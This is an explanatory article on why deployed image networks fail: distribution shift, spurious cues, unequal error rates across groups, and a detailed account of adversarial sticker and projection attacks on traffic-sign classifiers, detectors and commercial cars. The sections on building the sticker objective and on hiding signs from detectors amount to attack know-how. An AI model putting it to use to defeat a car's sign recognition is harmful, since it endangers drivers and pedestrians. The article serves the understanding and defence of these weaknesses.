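# Brittleness in deployed neural networks: stickers, spurious cues and racial bias

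## What does it mean for a neural network to be brittle?

A neural network is brittle when it scores well in testing and then fails on inputs that a person would find no harder than the rest. In systems that process images, for example, a few stickers can make a network label a stop sign as a different sign. A network that recognises cows in pastures can miss a cow on a beach. A face recognition system can confuse strangers more often in one racial group than in another. Any of these systems may have been right on nearly every picture its developers tried, so such failures often appear only in use.

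### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores a digital image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. A neural network performs arithmetic on those numbers in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer. A function called softmax usually rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

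A network turns its scores into a decision crudely, by choosing the label with the highest score. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) writes the scores for an image x as a list, f(x), and the decision as F(x) = argmax f(x). If "stop sign" gets 0.51 and "speed limit" gets 0.49, the answer is "stop sign", but moving 0.02 from the first score to the second changes it to "speed limit". Many systems also act only when the top score reaches a set threshold. The scores look like probabilities, but Cresswell cautions that they are unreliable measures of confidence, and a network can give a wrong label a score close to 1.

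The scores refer to different things in different systems. A classifier assigns one label from a fixed list to an image. An object detector locates and labels the objects in a scene by scoring many rectangular boxes of different sizes. A detector is harder to fool than a classifier because someone who wants to hide a sign from it has to cause errors in many boxes at once, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

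A face matcher finds the face in a picture, converts it to a list of numbers called a template, and compares that template with those of known people in a database, or gallery. It returns a list of candidates with similarity scores rather than choosing from a fixed set of labels. To measure missed matches, NIST sets a threshold score and counts an error if the right person is missing from the list or scores below the threshold.

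### Training, testing and distribution shift

In supervised learning, an algorithm sets the network's weights using images that developers have collected with their correct labels. Developers run the images through the network and compute a loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. To check the result, developers keep some of the labelled images out of training as a test set. Test accuracy is the share of those images that the network labels correctly.

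Researchers usually make a test set by splitting one collection of images at random. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, the training and test images then come from the same distribution, with the same cameras, places and habits of photography behind them, so test accuracy measures average performance on data like the training data. In their toy example, a small network had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would all have passed the original test, so a high score could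 not show which rule the network had learned.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In a subpopulation shift, the mix of cases changes. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, contains very few blond men, so a network trained on it to recognise blond hair typically learns to use "man" as a sign of "not blond", and it does worse wherever blond men are more common. In a domain shift, the setting changes, as when a network trained on tissue slides from three hospitals is used on slides from a fourth.

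Even a mild shift in the data lowers accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark whose standard evaluation set contains 50,000 images in 1,000 categories (*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, 2026). Other researchers later collected a new set of photographs, ImageNet-V2, by much the same procedure. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. All 78 models with ordinary training scored lower on the new photographs than on the old, although people do about equally well on both. Models that were more robust to artificial changes, such as added noise or simulated fog, were often little or no more robust to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most, but not in every case.

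The gap persisted in networks built after 2020. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) reports that CoOp, a tuned version of a network trained on captioned images, scored 71.5% on ImageNet, 64.2% on ImageNet-V2 and 48.0% on sketches of the same kinds of object. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), most benchmarks for newer models that combine images and text still use everyday photographs like those in training, so strong results may not carry over to medical images, charts or unusual lighting.

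### False positives and false negatives

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error that have different consequences. A false positive is an alarm or match that should not have occurred, and a false negative is one that should have occurred but did not. In face recognition, NIST defines a false positive as the "incorrect association of two subjects" and a false negative as the "failed association of one subject".

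Suppose a shop's cameras check 1,050 visitors against a watch list, and 50 of them are on it. The system raises an alarm for 45 of those 50 and for 20 of the other 1,000. That is 5 false negatives, a rate of 10%, and 20 false positives, a rate of 2%. The system classified 1,025 of the 1,050 visitors correctly, or 97.6%, but 20 of its 65 alarms, nearly a third, were for people who were not on the list.

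Raising the threshold would cut the false alarms but let more listed people through. Which error to accept depends on the use. NIST contrasts uses where the person is expected to be in the database, such as a face check at an aircraft door, with uses where the person is expected not to be, such as a casino's check for compulsive gamblers.

If the 1,000 unlisted visitors consist of two groups of 500, and 4 of the false alarms fall on one group and 16 on the other, the false alarm rates are 0.8% and 3.2%. A member of the second group is four times as likely to be falsely flagged under the same software and threshold, and the overall rate of 2% doesn't show this difference.

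### Deliberate alterations

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while people still read it correctly. If the alteration stays within one visible area, such as a sticker or a printed poster, it is called an adversarial patch. The attack harms people who rely on the system, such as passengers in a car that misses a sign. A repair has to either keep the model's output stable under alterations the attacker chooses or add another source of information that the attacker cannot alter as easily.

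Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the discovery in image networks in December 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". Random noise did far less damage. Noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits barely readable left 51% of them correctly classified, while much fainter crafted changes left none. Networks trained on entirely separate data also misclassified many of the altered images. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step that moves every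 pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They compared good test results to a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data but fails on other inputs.

The idea was older than the image networks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues independently developed a similar method and used it to get malicious PDF files past detection software. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces the field back to 2004, when researchers got past spam filters by carefully changing a few words, and mentions fake fingerprints from before that. Later work extended the attack from image files to physical objects, including stop signs with stickers. The weakness persists,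 and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes that small changes to the input can fool most convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

### Spurious cues

A network can fail in much the same way with no attacker present. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it, such as grass in pictures of cows. Geirhos and colleagues describe a more serious case, a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token visible in the image, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates of the disease differ between hospitals. A learned decision rule that relies on a spurious cue is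 called a shortcut.

This brittleness comes from how people collected the data and from a training procedure that rewards any feature that lowers the loss. Theories differ on why networks favour some cues over others. The failures harm people whose circumstances don't fit the usual pattern, like the patients of the new hospital. To repair the fault, developers must first notice the link between cue and answer, then break it in the data or in the training.

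### Error rates that differ between groups

A system may also err more often on some groups of people than on others. Cresswell gives a simple measure of this called accuracy disparity, which is the highest accuracy on any group minus the lowest. The measure is crude, since a system that is equally inaccurate for every group has a disparity of zero, and two groups with equal accuracy can still suffer different errors, one from false alarms and the other from misses.

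A spurious cue is one of several possible causes. The training data may include few people from a particular group. The camera may be badly positioned. NIST notes that the vertical angle of a face affects most recognition algorithms, and that many cameras would not be adjusted for a person's height. An operator may also have chosen the threshold using one group's error rate and then applied it to everyone. The repair has to match the cause, so new training data will do little to fix errors caused by a badly positioned camera.

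Brittleness harms people who did not choose the system and may not know it is running. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken face matches, as of March 2026.

### What an average conceals

Good average accuracy can hide any of these failures. Failures tied to groups or spurious cues may barely lower the average when they affect few of the test pictures. If 95% of the test pictures show the usual pattern and a network gets 99% of those right but only 60% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 97%. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes high average accuracy with unacceptably low accuracy for some subgroups as a common result of shortcuts. An ordinary test set contains no deliberately altered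 pictures, so its average doesn't measure how well a network handles them.

Average accuracy can mislead even when testers include altered images. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two images and two possible labels. Before the alteration, the correct label scores 0.9 on one image and 0.6 on the other; afterwards, it scores 0.6 on one and 0.2 on the other. Accuracy falls from two out of two to one out of two, whichever image has the lower score afterwards. But which image it is matters if the system acts only on scores of 0.8 or more. If the image that scored 0.9 now scores 0.6, the system stops acting on a correct answer for that image. If it now scores 0.2, the wrong label scores 0.8, and the system acts on an error where it used to act on the correct answer.

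### Why evidence for one failure is not evidence for another

Writers often group the three failures together. Geirhos and colleagues list invisible alterations, unfamiliar backgrounds and high error rates on minority faces, and argue that many such failures are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) likewise find traces of shortcut learning in adversarial vulnerability and in bias towards majority groups, and hope for a unified solution. They have a point, because the categories overlap. A network can use race or gender as a spurious cue, and the shortcut then causes a disparity between groups.

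Fixing one of these failures can make another worse, which suggests that they are not all one problem. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) examined twenty models that had been through adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made against it during training. These models relied on image backgrounds more than ordinary models did. Their explanation is that an attacker can make only a limited total change, and has to spread it more thinly if the network uses the background as well as the object, so relying on a spurious cue can be a defence.

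The conflict does not always arise. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that training on altered data can reduce reliance on a spurious cue when the cue is only moderately tied to the answer and the limit on alterations applies to each input value separately. The experiments used synthetic data, so it is unclear how often real images meet these conditions.

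Group disparities can also change independently of robustness. *FairSAM* (2025) reports that methods that raise overall accuracy on corrupted images can widen the gaps between demographic groups. Cresswell collects results in which steps to make a model fairer left it easier to attack. So a sticker that fools a sign classifier is not evidence that a face matcher's error rates differ by race. Equal error rates across groups also wouldn't show that a face matcher can withstand the printed eyeglass frames that, according to NIST, researchers once used to make face recognition systems mistake one person for another.

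## How can stickers make a network misread a stop sign?

An attacker on the street can change the scene in front of a car's camera but can't edit the image files. Any stickers must therefore work even though printing shifts their colours and the camera records them from varying distances and angles. In 2017 researchers worked out how to design black and white stickers that do this. In a stationary test, the stickers made a classifier label a real stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions. The researchers' method drew on earlier attacks that used printed photographs and printed spectacle frames.

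### Early attacks with printed images

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered ImageNet photographs without designing the changes to survive printing. They changed pixel values by at most 16 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, printed the images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on. Inception v3, a widely used classifier, correctly labelled 80% of the unaltered images in these photographs, but only 36% of those altered with the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. A finer attack, which took many small steps towards an unlikely label, reduced accuracy to 1% on the digital files but only to 60% on the photographs of the printouts. Its alterations depended on exact pixel values, which printing and photography disturb.

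Later work overcame much of this problem. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment with six printed images. Ordinary faint alterations again failed once printed, but alterations designed to account for printing still worked and reduced accuracy to zero in many of the tests.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (October 2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled face recognition by putting strong colours on only a small area, the frames of a pair of spectacles. Three people wearing the printed frames avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable. One wearer, a South Asian woman, passed as a Middle Eastern man 88% of the time, but a Middle Eastern man passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16% of the time. The wearers' distance, pose and lighting varied little, whereas a driver approaches a road sign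 from far away and often at an angle.

### Building the objective

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) set out to make a pattern that works under those changing conditions. They used optimisation, in which a computer starts with a candidate pattern and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce a score. The better the pattern suits the attacker, the lower the score. The formula for the score is called the objective, and each of its terms deals with a different obstacle.

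An attacker wants a network to give a single image x of a stop sign the wrong label y*, such as "Speed Limit 45". The attacker changes the image's pixels by δ, and the network's scores for the altered image are f(x + δ). The loss J(f(x + δ), y*) is small when the wrong label gets a high score. The attacker reduces this loss by adjusting δ, without changing the network's weights as a developer would in training.

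With the loss alone, the computer would be free to paint a speed limit sign over the stop sign. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the size of the change, written ‖δ‖, with a number λ that sets how heavily size counts:

minimise λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

Szegedy and colleagues had used much the same search on image files in 2013. That search can alter the whole picture, including the sky and trees behind the sign, which an attacker can't repaint and which look different from each position on the road. To prevent this, Eykholt and colleagues multiplied the change δ by a mask M, a grid with ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else. The mask also sets the shape of the stickers. The researchers made some look like graffiti because people often see graffiti on signs and ignore it.

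Another term, the "non-printability score" (NPS), penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce. Sharif and colleagues had devised it for their spectacle frames. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances from that colour to every colour the printer can produce. If the printer can produce the colour exactly, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero and the colour adds no penalty. A colour far from everything printable adds a large penalty.

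The last change replaces the single image with many. The researchers photographed signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added artificial variations such as random crops and changes in brightness. For each image xᵢ, a function Tᵢ moves the pattern in the same way as the sign, so that it turns when the sign turns. The objective uses the average loss over all these images:

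minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

An attacker would then print the finished pattern, cut it out and stick it to the sign.

### Averaging over viewpoints

Averaging the loss over viewpoints favors a pattern that works fairly well from all of them over one that works very well from only one. Suppose there are three viewpoints, and the loss is the usual negative natural logarithm of the wrong label's score. A pattern that gives the wrong label a score of 0.99 from the first viewpoint and 0.10 from the other two has an average loss of 1.54. A pattern that gives it 0.60 from all three has an average loss of 0.51, so the computer selects the second pattern. A score of 0.60 is enough for the network to misread the sign, because the scores add up to 1 and no other label can score above 0.40.

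Fine details that help at one distance but hurt at another add little to the average, so the search tends to select features that the camera can record from both near and far. The finished stickers fit this description. With the most successful design, the network ranked "Speed Limit 45" first from every position, though with scores of only 0.37 to 0.79.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed the same idea at about the same time and named it Expectation Over Transformation. They simulated the different views instead of photographing them, which let them work with solid objects. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered colour pattern, and Inception v3 labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many sides. It gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. A baseball designed to pass as an espresso did so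 in 59 of 100 photographs.

Eykholt and colleagues argued that simulation can miss subtle physical effects, while Athalye and colleagues objected that photographing every object is laborious and doesn't extend easily to three dimensions. The turtle suggests that a rough simulation can be good enough, even with a printer that reproduced colours poorly. However, Athalye and colleagues found that averaging over a wider range of views generally requires a larger and more visible change. The change also isn't guaranteed to work for views outside that range.

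### The stop-sign experiment

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers to attack. They trained the first, a small network with three convolutional layers, on the 17 most common signs in a US collection, and it labelled 91% of its test images correctly. They trained the second on German signs but replaced the German stop signs with US ones, because they had no German stop signs to test outdoors. It labelled 95.7% of its test set correctly, and 99.4% of 181 stop sign photographs that the researchers took themselves.

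In the stationary test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 viewpoints, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the label they had chosen and labelled the unaltered sign correctly from the same place. For the drive-by test, they mounted a smartphone in a car, drove straight towards the sign from about 250 feet away at 0 to 20 mph, and used every tenth frame of the video. In both tests, they cropped the images by hand so the sign filled the picture.

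Researchers tried three designs on a stop sign: a full-size poster that looked like a faded stop sign, stickers resembling abstract art, and stickers resembling graffiti that spelled "LOVE" and "HATE".

| Design | Classifier | Label sought | Success from 15 viewpoints | Success in drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | US signs | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Art-like stickers | US signs | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
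| Graffiti-like stickers | US signs | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not tested |
| Art-like stickers | German signs | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti-like stickers failed from five viewpoints, all within 10 feet of the sign. From 15 feet and beyond, the classifier always labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45". The method also worked on a larger network, Inception v3. With a single sticker on a microwave oven, the network labelled the oven a phone from nine of ten positions.

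Cropping by hand made the attack easier, because each picture closely matched those used to design the stickers. When the researchers cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the art-like stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on the US-sign classifier and 60% on the German-sign classifier, but the classifiers still mislabeled the stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Random cropping therefore mostly changed which wrong label came out, which is still dangerous because a car could miss the stop sign with any wrong label.

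The car in the drive-by test only carried the phone, so the experiment did not test whether a self-driving car would brake. Later tests on commercial cars addressed this gap. The researchers also drove on a straight road and did not control the lighting.

### What the attacker needs to know

Eykholt and colleagues used white-box attacks, meaning they had complete access to the classifiers they attacked. Such access makes the search efficient, since the attacker can use the network's weights to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Eykholt and colleagues justified assuming this access by arguing that an attacker might reverse-engineer a car's model and that people who design defences should prepare for a strong opponent. They left open whether their stickers would work without it.

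In a transfer attack, the attacker designs an input using one model and tries it on another whose inner workings they don't know. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen altered image files transfer between networks. Kurakin and colleagues showed that printed images could transfer too. Some of their printed images fooled a phone app that ran a different model from the one used to design them.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) aimed for an attack that needs no knowledge of the scene. They averaged over thousands of situations, placing the patch in random photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations. They also dropped the usual requirement that the change be small, and let the patch completely replace part of the picture. When they put a printed patch next to a banana, the network VGG16 changed its answer from "banana" (97% score) to "toaster" (99%). The patch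 worked far better than a picture of a real toaster.

Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because a photograph may show several objects but a classifier has to choose one label, so it learns to pick out the most prominent object. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. Attackers could share such a pattern online and use it in places its designers never saw. A patch designed on four networks could also fool a fifth if it was large enough. But on an outside company's phone app, the patch worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture, possibly because the researchers had not adjusted its colours for printing.

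### Would the stickers fool a detector?

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois doubted that any of this threatened cars. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, they attacked YOLO, a fast object detector, with altered stop signs printed on ordinary paper. At half a metre, one of their attacks cut the share of signs that YOLO detected from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the same attack made almost no difference, as YOLO detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. They argued that a moving car would detect the sign correctly in most frames, and that adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact". However, they did not average over viewpoints when designing these signs, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that do.

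In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and a slower, more accurate detector, Faster R-CNN, on the Eykholt group's own photographs and videos of the stickered signs. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues pointed out that a classifier that reads cropped signs is of little use to a car, which first has to find the sign in a busy scene. Cropping and resizing by hand also removes much of the effect of distance and angle, which is the variation the stickers were supposed to withstand. A detector draws its boxes imprecisely, so a pattern inside the box shifts and changes size from one frame to the next. It also works with more detail than the 32-by-32-pixel images in the sticker experiment, and it can use the sign's surroundings as a clue. Lu and colleagues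 said that nobody had shown that a detector could be fooled, though they did not claim it was impossible.

Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry fooled a detector themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They designed altered stop signs using frames from many videos, but had to change the whole face of the sign drastically. Faster R-CNN found their most heavily altered printed sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a real sign nearby. It found two milder versions about as often as real signs. The attack worked only occasionally when they confined the change to a small area, as a sticker does. They suggested that the step in which a detector searches for boxes that might contain objects acts as a natural defence.

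Eykholt's group had more success with stickers. Their *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) describes a stop sign that YOLO v2, a newer version, detected only when the camera was close. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gives the full account. YOLO v2 divides a picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For the sign to go undetected, the "stop sign" score has to fall below the detection threshold in every box. The researchers therefore replaced the old loss with the highest "stop sign" score in any box and designed the sticker pattern to reduce it.

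The researchers' early patterns failed whenever the sign moved to a different part of the picture, much as Lu and colleagues had predicted. They solved this by including random positions and rotations in the average. They also replaced the penalty on the size of the change with one that favours smooth patterns, because pixelated ones worked less well from a distance. They then filmed the signs, starting from 30 feet away and continuing until the signs passed out of view. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector did not find the stop sign.

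| Design | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The researchers designed both patterns using YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well the attack transfers to another detector. Outdoors, the stickers kept YOLO v2 from detecting the sign in nearly two-thirds of frames, but kept Faster R-CNN from detecting it in fewer than one in five. An attacker who did not know which detector a car used would have been much less likely to succeed.

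In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN directly with full-size printed signs, altering the red area and leaving the white letters intact. They set each one beside a real stop sign in a car park and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 mph. The detector found the real sign in every frame, but it recognised the altered sign as a stop sign in only one of 1,217 frames across three designs.

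These signs had weaknesses too. In indoor tests, the detector recognised all three designs from an angle of 60 degrees. Chen and colleagues attributed this to not having simulated such steep views. The designs also transferred poorly to other detectors. Of seven shown photographs of one design, six found a stop sign in all 15 pictures. Another design did better, causing three of the seven to miss the sign in most of the pictures.

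Lu and colleagues were therefore right that the original stickers did not fool detectors, but their doubt that any printed pattern could was soon disproved. The underlying weakness also persists in newer networks. Yan and Yin (2025) reviewed a decade of research in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* and still described adversarial examples as a huge risk for automated driving.

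The danger on the road depends on the rest of the car's driving system. Eykholt and colleagues noted that they had attacked a detector in isolation, whereas a car processes images before and after detection and would usually base a decision on most of the frames it sees. Their stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2 in most frames, but the researchers left open whether this would make a complete driving system run a stop sign.

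## Do sticker attacks work on the cars and cameras people use?

Some sticker attacks work on commercial cars, but much less often than laboratory results suggest. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large-scale test on such cars, which tried three published attacks on four recent models. In 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack tested, the attack had no effect. In the other two, it hid a stop sign from one of the cars in every run. Earlier evidence came mostly from demonstrations on one or two products at a time, mainly Teslas and cameras made by the supplier Mobileye.

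### Early demonstrations, 2019 and 2020

In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, made a Tesla enter the oncoming lane by putting stickers on the road. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which recognises lanes from road markings and helps to steer. The lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) also describes a specially made image that set off the car's automatic wipers. The team steered the car with a gamepad too, but they had to break into its software first, so that demonstration is not evidence about how the car interprets images.

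Tesla replied that the wiper image was on a television directly in front of the windscreen, a situation no driver would encounter. It called the lane stickers "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Tesla did not dispute that the stickers had misled the car, and its defence relied on the driver noticing the error and reacting in time.

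In February 2020 the security company McAfee published 18 months of research on speed limit signs. Its researchers first designed stickers that made their own classifier misread a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. They then tested altered signs on 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera, and the display in one car showed 85 mph. The researchers tried fewer stickers, but the error persisted even with a single two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the "3". The camera was evidently easier to fool than McAfee's own classifier, which had needed four stickers in particular places. The tape also made the "3" look a little more like an "8", so this error is easier to understand than most that adversarial patterns cause.

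The misreading could affect the car's speed, because drivers of these Teslas could set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read. When the driver did this by double-tapping a lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. McAfee had told both companies about the problem in autumn 2019, and neither announced plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said that newer versions dealt with it, and McAfee could not fool a 2020 camera, though its tests of that camera were very limited. Tesla's newest cars at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read signs at all.

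Mobileye replied publicly that self-driving cars would use other sources, such as crowd-sourced maps, as well as cameras, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020). That reply was about future vehicles, but McAfee had tested cars that were already on the road.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, used "phantoms" instead of stickers. These are flat images from a projector or a digital billboard. A Tesla Model X braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. In another Tesla test, Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road because a stop sign appeared in a billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds. A Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance camera, gave false notifications about projected road signs. The researchers did not need to know how either system worked or to optimise a pattern,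 because the systems had never learned to distinguish a real object from a picture of one. An attacker could also do this remotely, through a hacked billboard or a drone with a projector, and leave no evidence.

Neither company accepted that this was a security flaw. Mobileye told the researchers there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", according to their account in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*. It reasoned that the system had seen an image of a street sign and was right to accept it. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop sign feature in the car. The researchers answered that switching it on did not affect the car's braking for a projected person, or another test in which projected lane markings led the car towards oncoming traffic.

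Mobileye was partly right, because its camera correctly recognised pictures of signs, as it was built to do. But the camera could not determine whether a sign was really on the road, which a driver needs to know.

These demonstrations showed that products on sale could fail in dangerous ways. Each team chose its targets and reported the attacks that worked, so the results don't show how common the weakness was.

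### Three attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The four were among five models they list: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which result belongs to which car.

They concentrated on hiding attacks, which try to stop a car from recognising a sign at all. They chose the three published methods that had already transferred between detectors in tests with real signs: the Eykholt group's 2018 sticker attack on detectors, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues, who had also fooled one commercial car of an unnamed model.

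Wang and colleagues could not look inside the cars' software, so all their tests were transfer attacks, using patterns they designed on two publicly available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Of the four cars, one recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both. With five pairings of car and sign, three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations.

The researchers set up the signs on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. They started each run about 50 metres away, drove towards the sign at 5 mph, and repeated each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

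Only two combinations of method and model hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both types of sign: the Eykholt group's method with a pattern designed on Faster R-CNN, and Zhao's method with YOLO v5. Both succeeded in all three runs, but neither method hid the speed limit sign from the same car. Jia's method had earlier worked on a commercial car, but it fooled none of the four cars in this test.

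The attacks succeeded in 6.67% of combinations, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for unfamiliar detectors. However, a commercial car can also be easier to fool than a research model. The Eykholt group's method worked on other research detectors only 18.9% of the time, but one version of it fooled this car in every run.

Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the low success rate. None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues re-created the attacks from the papers and from conversations with their authors. They tested the copies on the detectors used in the original work, where they succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the papers. Still, two patterns made by the same method can differ, so the originals might have worked a little better or worse on the cars.

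Three runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack that succeeded on a third of all drives would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. The evidence of failure is stronger for the attacks as a group, because 28 combinations would be unlikely to all fail in every run if many of them worked that often. Wang and colleagues limited the runs because more would have taken all day, and the light would have changed. They tested in bright sunshine at very low speed, so their results are weak evidence about night, rain or ordinary traffic.

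The four cars may also be less representative of the market than they seem. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. They get this figure by adding up all the sales of the five possible brands, including one they did not test. They also assume that every model from a brand uses the same system.

Success rates on research models have remained high since then. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 90% for patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign, where drivers are less likely to notice them. Given the results of the car park tests, this figure is a poor guide to what would happen on a commercial car.

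### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found that the attacks were so much less effective on cars partly because of how cars store what they detect. Most research on sign attacks measures the share of video frames in which a detector fails. But once three of the four cars had detected a sign, they kept it in memory across frames until they had passed its location, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization.

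Researchers tested whether cars store the signs they detect. They showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. If the car had stored a speed limit sign, the limit would appear on its display as it passed that place. If it had stored a stop sign, the stop symbol would disappear from the display there. Three of the cars did this in every run, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, usually keeps a lost object for no more than about three seconds.

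The design makes sense for drivers. A new speed limit applies from the sign onwards, so a car that displayed it early could encourage the driver to speed up too soon. A stop sign still applies if a lorry briefly blocks the view. As a side effect, anyone who wants to hide a sign has to keep it hidden for the whole approach, because one brief detection may be enough for the car to remember it.

The table compares the four cars. Each pairing of car and sign faced six attacks.

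| Car | Sign | Remembered the sign after 60 seconds | Attacks that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

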